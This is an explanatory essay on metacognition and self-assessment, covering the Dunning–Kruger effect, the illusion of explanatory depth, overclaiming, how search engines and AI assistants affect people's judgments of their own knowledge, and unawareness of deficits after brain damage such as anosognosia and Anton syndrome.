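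*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025) reports that autistic participants judged their performance on a reasoning task more accurately than non-autistic participants did. The researchers argue that this rules out an artefact, which would have produced equally large errors in both groups. But the noise-plus-bias account predicts a weaker Dunning–Kruger pattern in any group whose members have less optimistic hunches or correct them further towards the truth. The result suggests that the two groups assess themselves differently, but not that unskilled people have a special deficit.

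### Can they tell their right answers from their wrong ones?

People's estimates of their total scores are a poor measure of insight because they can be right by luck. In 2022, McIntosh and colleagues therefore also asked their 151 students to rate their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles, from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain").

Students who solved fewer puzzles were worse at telling which ones they had solved. Skill correlated at 0.66 with meta-*d*′, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This supports part of the dual-burden account, but meta-*d*′ normally rises with skill anyway.

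On a stronger version of the account, low performers also make worse use of the information they have. If so, their M-ratios, which adjust for skill, should be lower. McIntosh and colleagues found no sign of this. The correlation between M-ratio and skill was −0.13, which was not reliably different from zero.

They also tested whether poor discrimination caused the overestimation, by estimating how much of the link between skill and overestimated rank ran through the students' scores and how much through the measures of insight. The overall link was −0.54, with −0.69 running through scores and +0.15 through insight, so differences in insight slightly reduced the effect. The large figure for scores was expected because overestimation is the self-estimate minus the score. The figure for insight is more informative because it should have been clearly negative on Kruger and Dunning's account.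 The less skilled had less insight, but that was not why they overestimated themselves. In 2019, McIntosh and others had found much the same when people pointed at a dot or remembered its position.

### Are they the most confident?

The students Kruger and Dunning tested do not fit the popular claim that the least skilled people rate themselves highest. In the two logic studies and the grammar study, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves but still ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves. The nearest thing to an exception is in the first logic study, where the bottom quarter thought they had got 14.2 answers right on average and the top quarter thought 14.0, a trivial difference between groups of 11 and 13 people.

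Ratings of individual answers provide clearer evidence. In the 2022 puzzle study, less skilled students had fewer right answers to be confident about, but they were less confident even after McIntosh and colleagues accounted for this. The weakest students were only slightly more confident in their right answers than the strongest students were in their wrong answers.

McIntosh and colleagues argue that the weakest students were less confident than others, and appropriately so. The second claim is harder to establish, because these students did little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged about 2.3, near the middle of the scale. The researchers reply that the strongest students gave similar ratings to their wrong answers, so 2.3 may be how people express uncertainty on such a scale. That is plausible, but the scale doesn't use percentages, so nobody can say what rating a guess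 should get. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and most of the questions are hard for a weak student. The ratings are good evidence that low performers are less confident than others, but not that they are well calibrated.

In the 2026 study, 537 people in the UK answered 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability, and again rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. People who knew more were more confident (a correlation of 0.26). On the fitted line, confidence rose from 2.0 at the lowest score (28%) to 2.7 at the highest (97%). People who were more sceptical of official information about Covid knew slightly less and were slightly less confident in their answers. The sample included very few strong sceptics, so we can't tell from it how confident committed opponents of vaccination are.

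How researchers ask about confidence can change the result. McIntosh and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Claessens and others, in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a multiple-choice quiz about Covid. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their overall knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from these ratings makes the least knowledgeable people look the most overconfident. But when participants rated their certainty about each answer, the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best. The worst performers seem to have had some sense of their ignorance while answering, but not to have used it when rating their overall knowledge.

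People can still be both wrong and very sure when they consistently apply the wrong method, which McIntosh and colleagues allow as a special case. Kruger and Dunning's card problems may be an example. Many people turn over the cards named in the rule, the A and the 7, and this method feels equally sensible on every problem. This would explain how students with almost no right answers could believe they had more than five. Even so, they were less sure of themselves than the students in the top quarter, who had solved all ten problems and thought they had solved nearly nine.

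## Why do people think they understand what they cannot explain?

People feel that they understand how a zip works because they have used zips since childhood, know what a zip is for, and can picture the slider moving up the teeth. Hardly anyone ever has to explain how it works, so most people never find out that their explanation would be wrong. The students who failed Kruger and Dunning's card problems, by contrast, had given answers that somebody could mark.

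In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they can explain something in more detail than they can.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep explanations.
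2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zip.
3. They wrote out how four of the items worked, step by step, saying how each step caused the next.
4. They tried to answer a question about the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower. Later researchers calculated from two of the studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). In Wilson and Marsh's *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (2024), students rated their understanding of twelve household devices, including zips and locks, and the average fell from 4.12 to 3.40. So people usually begin near the middle of the scale, rather than claiming to be experts, and end a little below it. Telling people in advance that they would be tested made the drop smaller but did not remove it,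 according to a passage of the 2002 paper quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

The explanations themselves tend to be poor. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that people asked about cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may come up with only one or two correct components, and may then connect those wrongly. (People who try to draw a bicycle often run the chain around both wheels, which would make it very hard to steer.)

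Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011), the illusion was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures. If people were simply overconfident about everything, the drop should have been similar for all four kinds of knowledge.

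Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons for the difference. The first is that people can see many of a device's parts. You can figure out much of how a can opener works by looking at it, and you may mistake what you could figure out for something you already know. In their data, the illusion was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms.

A second reason is that people confuse what a thing does with how it does it. Ordinary language encourages this confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. A person who can use the speaker may therefore say, without much exaggeration, that they know how it works.

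Third, an explanation has no obvious end. You either name a capital or you don't, but you can always ask what makes the next part of a lock move, and it is hard to say in advance how far your knowledge goes. Finally, people have found out how well they can recount film plots and cook pasta because they do both often, but they seldom explain locks to anyone. Someone rating their knowledge of a capital can also try to recall it first, whereas nobody rehearses a whole explanation of a lock before picking a number. People presumably rate their understanding by how much comes to mind, as they do with the feeling of knowing.

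These reasons don't explain why the illusion is larger for some topics than for others of the same kind. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Perhaps people judge what they know partly by what they think they should know. Gaviria and Corredor's earlier work on history found signs of this, as the illusion was larger for topics that people thought it more desirable to understand. But desirability had no direct effect in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, so this explanation is doubtful for now.

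### Does explaining anything make people more modest?

If people lower their rating of how well they understand zips because they have discovered a gap in that knowledge, their rating for helicopters should not change. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. People rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

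| | The thing they explained | The five things they did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Experiment 2 (devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (devices, nature, economics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain a zip also thought they knew less about helicopters than they had before. In Experiment 3, the effect extended to quite different subjects, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects Americans. Ratings of understanding even fell somewhat among people who had only copied out a paragraph about a bedroom. The usual procedure has no control group, so it can't separate this kind of drop from the effect of explaining. By these figures, about half of the drop for the explained device in Experiment 2 would have happened without the explanation, as would about 70% of the drop in Experiment 3.

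Ratings may fall because people interpret "understanding" more strictly once they have seen what kind of explanation the researchers want. To prevent this, in the later experiments Meyers and colleagues specified before the first rating that understanding meant being able to give the whole causal chain. Ratings still fell more after explaining than after copying. Dropout is harder to rule out. The explanation groups ended up smaller than the control groups (119 people against 145 in Experiment 3), which suggests that some people gave up when they saw the task, and those who stayed may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that if dropout had produced the effects, one would expect them to be larger in Experiment 3, where more people seem to have dropped out, but they were smaller.

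Wilson and Marsh had their students explain six of the twelve devices. Ratings fell more for the six they did not explain, by about 0.9 points compared with 0.5 for the explained ones, judging by the reported averages. The order may account for the difference, because the students always re-rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations.

The students also learned something about their understanding of the particular devices they explained. Those whose explanations contained fewer causal links, or who thought their explanations were less complete, lowered their ratings of those devices more. The quality of their explanations did not predict how much they lowered their other ratings.

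The illusion is still real. Someone who has just found that they were wrong about zips has good reason to doubt that they were right about locks, because they judged both in the same way. But this evidence does undermine the simple account in which each explanation reveals a particular gap. People may not even need to write an explanation. *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (2016), by Johnson, Murphy and Messer, reports nine experiments in which briefly thinking about how well they could explain something step by step reduced people's overestimates nearly as much as writing the explanation, and took about a twentieth of the time.

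### Texts that contradict themselves

People also seldom test their feeling that they understand what they read. In 1979 the psychologist Ellen Markman read short passages to schoolchildren and asked them to help her improve the writing. One passage said that fish at the bottom of the ocean cannot see colours because it is completely dark there, and then that some of these fish recognise their food by its colour. Many of the children, including some as old as twelve, did not notice the contradiction.

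Adults also overestimate how well they understand what they read. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked college students to look for contradictions in short factual texts and rate how well they had understood them. Students often missed the contradictions and still rated their understanding highly. Glenberg and colleagues called this the illusion of knowing, which *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* (Avhustiuk, Pasichnyk and Kalamazh, 2018) defines as believing that one has understood when one has not.

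Readers who miss a contradiction may still have understood the text. Good readers expect a text to make sense and often repair a slip without noticing, for example by assuming that a few deep-sea fish must carry their own light. This habit is useful in ordinary reading, but it is a weaker excuse for people who are looking for contradictions, because they have a reason to check whether the sentences agree as written.

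Later researchers mostly stopped planting contradictions and asked the more practical question of whether people can tell which of several texts they have understood best. In the usual experiment, students read half a dozen texts, rate their understanding of each, and take a test on all of them. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko reported in 2007 that the average gamma correlation between ratings and test scores in such studies was only about 0.27. Leaving out ties, a student who rates one text above another will then do better on it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the ratings are not much help in deciding which chapter to reread.

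One likely reason is that students judge their understanding by how smoothly the reading went. A text can read smoothly because it is well written, because the reader already knows the subject, or because the reader has not stopped to work out the difficult parts. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson found in 2003 that students judged their understanding much more accurately if they first summarised each text from memory after a delay. Summarising immediately after reading helped far less. Delay also improves people's predictions of how well they will remember word pairs, probably for the same reason.

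Taking a test also helps people judge what they know, though too late to study more for it. Avhustiuk and colleagues had 262 Ukrainian students learn texts, statements and pairs of words, then judge their learning before and after answering questions. The illusion of knowing was more evident in the judgments made beforehand and more common among students with lower grades.

### Terms that do not exist

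To test whether people understand a text or a zip, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues avoided this problem in 2003 by asking people about things that nobody can know. Their questionnaire asks people to rate how familiar they are with names and terms from subjects such as history and physical science. One in five is invented, so terms like "plates of parallax" and "cholarine" appear among real ones like "plate tectonics" and "photon". Claiming to know the invented ones is called overclaiming.

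The number of invented terms a person claims to know is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they can tell real terms from invented ones. Suppose Marta says she recognises 90% of the real terms and 40% of the invented ones, while Piet says he recognises 60% and 10%. Marta overclaims four times as often, but signal detection theory rates them as equally good at telling the terms apart, with a *d*′ of about 1.5 each. Marta is just more willing to say yes. Paulhus and colleagues therefore calculated two scores, one for knowledge and one for the tendency to claim it.

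Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked what makes people claim knowledge of things that do not exist. In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance, then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were made up ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. In other studies, people overclaimed more in subjects where they felt expert than in subjects where they did not, and feeling expert was still linked to overclaiming when people were warned that some terms were invented.

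These results are correlations, so Atir and colleagues also tried to change how expert people felt. They gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography and were more likely to say they had heard of American towns that do not exist.

The experiments give little support for treating overclaiming as lying, although some researchers have used it to detect people who exaggerate in job applications or surveys. The participants had nothing obvious to gain, and the warning that some terms were false gave them a reason to be careful. Anyone who has had a mortgage also knows the words in "fixed-rate deduction" well, so the term feels familiar, much as 25 × 39 felt familiar to people who had just seen 25 + 39. Someone who feels this and believes they know about finance may honestly conclude that they must have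 come across the term. Steven Ludeke and Guido Makransky, who gave the questionnaire to a large community sample in 2016, found that overclaiming had little relation to other signs that people were misrepresenting themselves. Some people no doubt bluff on such questionnaires, but researchers cannot identify them from a high score.

Someone who knows a subject thoroughly could reject an invented term by reasoning, "If there were such a thing as a fixed-rate deduction, I would know what it was, so there isn't." This lack-of-knowledge inference ought to work best for experts, but it requires a person to notice first that they don't know the term. The people who felt expert did not seem to notice this, because the words in the term were familiar.

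### Other people's knowledge

Keil thinks shallow understanding is less alarming than it sounds. Scientists have gaps too, he argues, and science works because they know when to rely on each other. For example, many researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become pictures, but they have good reason to trust the people who do understand it. Everyone else relies on locksmiths and plumbers in the same way. On this view, the illusion of explanatory depth arises partly because people mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own.

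In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people think they understand a phenomenon better when scientists understand it. They described invented discoveries, such as a kind of rock that glows, and told some people that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon and others that scientists had not yet explained it. Nobody read an explanation, yet people rated their own understanding of the rocks higher if scientists understood them. This difference disappeared when the scientists understood the rocks but were keeping the explanation secret, so it was not simply because a solved problem sounds easier. People's sense of understanding seems to depend on whether they could get the knowledge if they wanted it.

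Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to search online for explanations of things like how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather and American history. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher. According to Medical Xpress' *Online illusion* (2015), the researchers ran nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

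Several of these experiments dealt with obvious objections. The effect remained when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, so it did not come from learning more. It did not extend to questions about people's own lives, which no search engine can answer, so searching had not made people more confident about everything. When asked to choose a picture showing how active their brain would be while answering, those who had searched picked more active brains, which means they were not just counting what they could look up on their phones.

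Other researchers have since found similar effects. In 2021 Adrian Ward had people answer general-knowledge questions with or without Google, then predict how well they would do on another quiz without outside help. Those who had used Google expected to do better. The effect disappeared when Ward slowed the search results, perhaps because the wait reminded people that the answers came from Google. In 2023 Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the original finding across four experiments and showed that the pictures on web pages were not the cause.

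The wider claim that the internet changes how people see their own minds has weaker support. A 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that difficult questions make people think of computers, but a large replication project failed to reproduce this result in 2018. Access to the internet can also make people more cautious. In a 2015 study by Amanda Ferguson and colleagues, people who could look up answers they didn't know were less willing to say they knew an answer, and their feeling of knowing was weaker. This is compatible with Fisher's findings, because people who are about to look something up lose nothing by admitting ignorance, whereas those in Fisher's experiments had already searched successfully and had no more searching to do.

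### Working with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can write an explanation as well as supply facts, so a person may hand in good work without working through the reasoning. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of deep understanding will increase as outside help becomes easier to use. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support this prediction, but they measure several kinds of self-assessment, which don't all go wrong in the same way.

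People can also overestimate how well they have done with help. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants gained about 3 points from the AI but overestimated their scores by about 4. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. The usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers, disappeared. The 3-point gain was measured against people who had done the problems earlier without AI, not against a randomly assigned group. It is also debatable whether participants misjudged their own ability or ChatGPT's, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from ChatGPT has overrated it at least as much as themselves.

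People also misjudge how much AI help speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is out of date, but the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work. *The efficiency-gain illusion (2026)* found that people used AI more often than predicted, especially on easy versions of a task. It found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort on those easy versions.

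A third kind of judgment is closer to the illusion of explanatory depth, because it concerns what people can do after help is taken away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks during practice than those without AI, but 17% lower marks in an exam taken without it, and they did not think they had done worse. Pupils who used a version designed to give hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, but believed they had done better.

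The errors described so far are all overestimates, but *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)* found underestimates. Its 704 participants were divided among five conditions, one without AI and four with it, and predicted how many of the six questions in a final test they would get right. People in every condition underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.93 questions without AI and between 0.53 and 0.68 with it. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but if anything the predictions of those who had used AI were closer to the truth. Some conditions also included feedback or rewards meant to stop people from relying on the AI, but the group that had only the AI underestimated itself too. AI help therefore doesn't make people overrate themselves on every task.

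*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in people's awareness and judgment of their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI. But people who seldom check their own work may also be the ones who hand most of it over, so experiments are needed to show which causes which.

There is less evidence on resolution. *Designing Against Deskilling* measured it as the chance that a person is more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones, counting ties as half. This averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI alone. The researchers could calculate it only for people who had at least one right and one wrong answer, about 80 in each group. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from a slight improvement with AI to a loss of about 0.14, more than half of the 0.25 advantage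 that people without AI had over guessing.

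## What happens when monitoring is damaged or receives no signal?

People who overrate their understanding of a zip usually find out when they try to explain one, but some people with brain damage fail at a task and still don't notice. In 1995 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described a woman, F.D., whose left side was paralysed after a stroke. She told him she could use both hands. When he asked her to point at his nose with her left hand, it lay still, but she said she was pointing and that her hand was about two inches away. When he asked her to clap, she moved her right hand as if the left were meeting it, and said she was clapping.

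F.D. had anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own neurological deficit. People can be unaware of many deficits, including memory loss and blindness, but paralysis of one side of the body is the classic example.

Doctors test for anosognosia by asking patients about the paralysis and then asking them to move. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes one such interview. The examiner starts with questions such as "why are you in the hospital?", then asks whether the patient can move their left arm, and finally asks them to touch the examiner's hand with it and say whether they did. Patients who admit the paralysis score 0. Those who deny it but admit they did not reach the hand score 1, and those who deny it and say they reached the hand score 2. A score of 1 or 2 counts as anosognosia.

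Estimates of the prevalence of anosognosia for hemiplegia vary widely. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, while *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found 33–58% and others that found 20–44%. The estimates depend on when patients are tested, because the condition often clears up within three months. They probably also depend on how patients are scored. A patient who scores 1 has just noticed a failure but has not concluded that the arm is paralysed, and a stricter test might not count them.

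Anton syndrome is a much rarer condition in which blind people claim to see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied having lost her sight, and who invented descriptions of her surroundings. Strokes had damaged the visual areas at the back of her brain. In such cases the eyes can be healthy, and the pupils may still react to light.

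Nearly everyone assumes they would know if their arm were paralysed or if they were blind. For most people this is true, which makes it the safest case of epistemic closure. But brain damage can make the assumption false while it still feels just as obvious.

### Where the fault might lie

These patients may have no error to notice. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles, predicts how the body's position will change, and compares the prediction with what the senses report. If a stroke stops someone from forming the intention to move their left arm, the brain predicts no movement and the arm doesn't move, so the prediction matches what happened.

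If this is right, the patients are not trying to move. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues tested this in 2012 by asking people to draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other. In healthy people, drawing the circles makes the lines bulge into ovals. The lines also bulged when patients with anosognosia were asked to draw circles with a paralysed hand, but not when the patients knew they were paralysed. So at least some patients with anosognosia do plan the movement. They may feel that they have moved because they experience the plan and nothing corrects it.

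A second possibility is that part of the brain registers the failure, but the information does not reach the processes behind what the person believes and says. According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, patients often deny their paralysis in words while acting as though they knew about it. For instance, someone might insist that both arms work but lift a tray from the middle with one hand. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests a similar disconnection in people who deny their blindness. It describes the cause as unknown, but presents damage to the nerve fibres beneath the parietal lobe, which would disconnect the visual areas from others, as more likely than damage to the cortex alone.

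*Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* reports a man who could see nothing but light after a stroke in the visual areas on both sides of his brain, but did not deny his blindness. Five years later, aged 57, he had another stroke and developed Anton syndrome, denying that he was blind. His first stroke shows that someone can lose nearly all their sight through damage to these areas and know it. The second stroke presumably damaged something else as well, but we can't tell what from one case.

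Patients who are unaware of a deficit can sometimes recognize it when they are shown the evidence in a different form. Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi (2016), in *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*, describe two patients with anosognosia for paralysis who became aware of their paralysis when they watched themselves on video, one 15 days after a stroke and the other 89 days after. Both could already see their own arms directly. Perhaps the video helped because they were not trying to move while they watched it, so no planned movement competed with what they saw.

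The third possibility is that the person notices each failure but never revises their picture of themselves. This is the "petrified self" account of Alzheimer's disease, which Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) review in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*. People with Alzheimer's disease have trouble storing new information, including the fact that they have just forgotten something. When asked about their memory, they rely on an outdated self-model that was accurate when their memory was good.

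Unawareness is common in dementia. Bertrand and colleagues give estimates from 23% to 81%, and cite a study of 897 people in which 78% of those with dementia were unaware of their memory problems. In an experiment they describe, people with Alzheimer's disease and their spouses predicted their own and each other's scores on memory and language tests. The patients overestimated themselves but were accurate about their spouses.

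This may reflect a problem specific to self-knowledge, or the patients may have been relying on outdated pictures of both themselves and their spouses. The spouses had not declined as the patients had, so a picture of them that was years old would still be roughly right. The researchers therefore also asked about an invented patient with moderate impairment, but everyone overestimated that person, including the healthy spouses, so the comparison did not settle the question. More usefully, the patients lowered their estimates of themselves after taking the tests, so they could apparently still notice that a test had gone badly. On the petrified-self account, they would then fail to retain what they had learned.

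But memory loss cannot be the whole explanation. After surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, yet he knew that his memory was poor and apologised for it.

### Why don't they change their minds?

None of the three faults fully explains why F.D. did not realise that her arm was not moving. She could look at it, and people around her could tell her. A healthy person whose arm had gone numb would soon work out that something was wrong.

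Two-factor theories say that such patients have two impairments. The first explains where the false belief comes from. For example, the patient may get no sensation of failure, or may feel that a planned movement has happened. The second, a problem with evaluating beliefs, explains why the patient keeps this one despite the evidence. Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart took the idea from research on delusions and applied it to anosognosia in 2005.

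Some evidence for the second factor comes from a task unrelated to paralysis. In 2013 Roland Vocat and colleagues gave patients riddles in which successive clues narrowed down a word. Patients with anosognosia were too sure of their early guesses and tended to stick to them when later clues did not fit.

But many patients accept one deficit and deny another, which is odd if they can no longer evaluate beliefs properly. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises a study of 57 people with recent strokes in the right half of the brain. Ten knew about their weakness but not about their neglect, a tendency to ignore things on the left. This is easy to explain, because a limp arm is more obvious than a failure of attention. Two others knew about their neglect but not their weakness, which is harder to reconcile with a general failure of evaluation.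 Defenders of the theory can reply that the second factor, impaired evaluation, may be a matter of degree and does harm only where the first factor has supplied a false belief. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the second factor hard to test by looking at which deficits patients deny.

An older view is that the denial is motivated, perhaps because the patient cannot bear to know that they are paralysed. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn defended a version of this view in the 1950s, and emotion can still play a part in some current models.

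Self-protection does not explain the denial well on its own. Anosognosia for paralysis mostly follows damage to the right half of the brain, although losing the use of the right arm is at least as bad as losing the use of the left. (Damage to the left half often impairs speech, so doctors may miss some cases.) A person protecting themselves from bad news would also be unlikely to admit to paralysis but deny neglect, as the ten patients did. In 1987, Stefano Cappa and colleagues found that putting cold water in a patient's left ear, which stimulates the balance system, could briefly stop the denial, and it is hard to see why that would make the truth easier to bear.

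Motivation may still affect how strongly a patient denies a problem, or how quickly they accept it. Bertrand and colleagues warn that people with Alzheimer's disease may become depressed as they grow more aware of their condition, so a doctor who corrects a patient's denial does not necessarily help them.

### When memory and monitoring come apart

Koriat's work suggested that people with good memories monitor them well because most of what comes to mind is right. If monitoring depended only on that, people with equally poor memories should be equally bad at monitoring them.

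In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that follows long-term alcohol abuse and poor nutrition, with patients who had amnesia from other causes. They used Hart's method, in which people judge whether they would recognise answers they cannot recall. According to *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, the two groups recognised about the same number of answers, but the Korsakoff patients' feeling of knowing was much less accurate. The other patients' feeling of knowing was normal despite their poor memories.

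Conversely, some patients with frontal lobe damage are not amnesic but judge their own memories poorly. Korsakoff's syndrome often damages the frontal lobes as well as the areas whose damage causes amnesia, which would explain why the Korsakoff patients did worse than the others.

Koriat's theory can accommodate these results. Korsakoff patients are known for confabulating, and someone who brings a lot of wrong information to mind should have a misleading feeling of knowing. On this explanation, frontal damage makes the clues behind that feeling unreliable, rather than damaging a separate monitor. But the results rule out the simplest version of the idea, in which how accurately people judge their memory depends only on how good it is.

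Brain damage can impair the feeling of knowing without making confidence less accurate. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a study by David Schnyer and colleagues in which patients with damage low in the middle of the right frontal lobe had a less accurate feeling of knowing than other people, but were just as accurate in their confidence about answers they had already given.

Monitoring can also remain accurate when control fails. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* reports on people who learned word pairs, judged how likely they were to recall each one, and then chose how long to restudy it. Two patients made inaccurate judgments but used them sensibly, giving more time to the pairs they thought were hard. Two others judged accurately but ignored their judgments, and even spent longer on the easy pairs. With so few patients, some of these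 patterns could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if monitoring and control are different processes, as Nelson and Narens proposed.

### Betting on a picture never seen

If monitoring is separate from memory, part of it might deal specifically with things that are not in memory. In 2018, Kentaro Miyamoto, Yasushi Miyashita and colleagues looked for such a part in macaques.

The monkeys saw a series of pictures, indicated whether a test picture had been in the series, and then bet on their answer. A monkey with good insight should bet high when it is right and low when it is wrong. Brain scans showed that activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted how well the monkeys bet on new pictures, while activity in an area further back predicted how well they bet on pictures they had already seen.

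The researchers then injected the frontopolar cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons within a few millimetres. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance*, the monkeys could still tell new pictures from old ones and bet well on the old ones, but they became worse at betting on the new ones.

This is stronger evidence than a brain scan, because silencing the area changed what the monkeys did. A monkey that was drowsy or had lost interest in the reward should have bet badly on both kinds of picture. As evidence for the other half of the pattern, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, cite experiments in which areas further back supported judgments about *seen* pictures. In their own study, three monkeys with permanent damage to one of those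 areas remembered positions on a screen as well as other monkeys did, but had less insight into their own accuracy. These monkeys did not bet, so the researchers had to treat quick answers as confident ones, which is only a rough guide.

The University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) quotes Socrates and presents the result as a discovery about how we know that we know nothing. I think this misdescribes the task, because a monkey that correctly rejects a new picture knows it has not seen it before. The monkey is like John at the party, who says "no", rather than someone who says "I don't know" when asked for the bakery's telephone number. The frontopolar cortex seems to help the monkey decide how far to trust that "no", so the finding is more relevant to epistemic closure than to known unknowns.

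The area also has other functions, at least in people. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* cites studies in which damage to the front of the brain, or magnetic stimulation of it, affected people's confidence in ordinary visual decisions and their predictions of what they would remember. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) likewise treat the area as part of a general system for judging one's own decisions.

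Studies of whether the human frontopolar cortex specialises in absence have had mixed results. In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli* (2020), Mazor, Friston and Fleming found a pattern of frontopolar activity that was related to people's confidence about whether a faint stimulus was present, but not about which way it was tilted. When Mazor, Gong and Fleming repeated the comparison with 35 people in *Re-evaluating frontopolar and temporoparietal contributions to detection and discrimination confidence* (2023), confidence had similar effects in both tasks. The second result makes it less likely that the region specialises in absence, but it doesn't contradict the finding about monkeys' memories, because both experiments tested vision.

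*Imagining the future self through thought experiments* (Miyamoto, Rushworth and Shea, 2023) later proposes a broader role for the area, which is to keep track of alternatives to what one is currently choosing or believing. A monkey has to consider whether a picture might match any of the earlier ones to be sure that it is new, but needs only one match to know that it is old. On this view, insight into judgments about new pictures suffers because those judgments involve more comparison with alternatives. The 2018 experiment is therefore good evidence that macaques can lose insight into their judgments of absence without losing the ability to make them, but weak evidence that the brain has a mechanism dedicated to awareness of ignorance.

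### Gaps that healthy people do not notice

Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no light-sensitive cells. It is large enough to hide a person's head about two metres away. You can find it by closing your left eye, looking straight ahead, and holding up your right thumb at arm's length. If you slide the thumb slowly to the right without moving your eye, its tip should vanish about a hand's length from where you are looking.

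People had eyes for a long time before the French physicist Edme Mariotte reported the blind spot in the 1660s. They did not see a hole, because seeing one would require some signal that information was missing. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett put it, "the absence of representation is not the same as the representation of absence." (With both eyes open, each eye also covers the other's blind spot, so there was little reason to look for it.)

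F.D.'s condition may be partly similar, in that her brain may have received no sign that anything was wrong with her arm. But anyone can learn about the blind spot in a minute and believe in it from then on.

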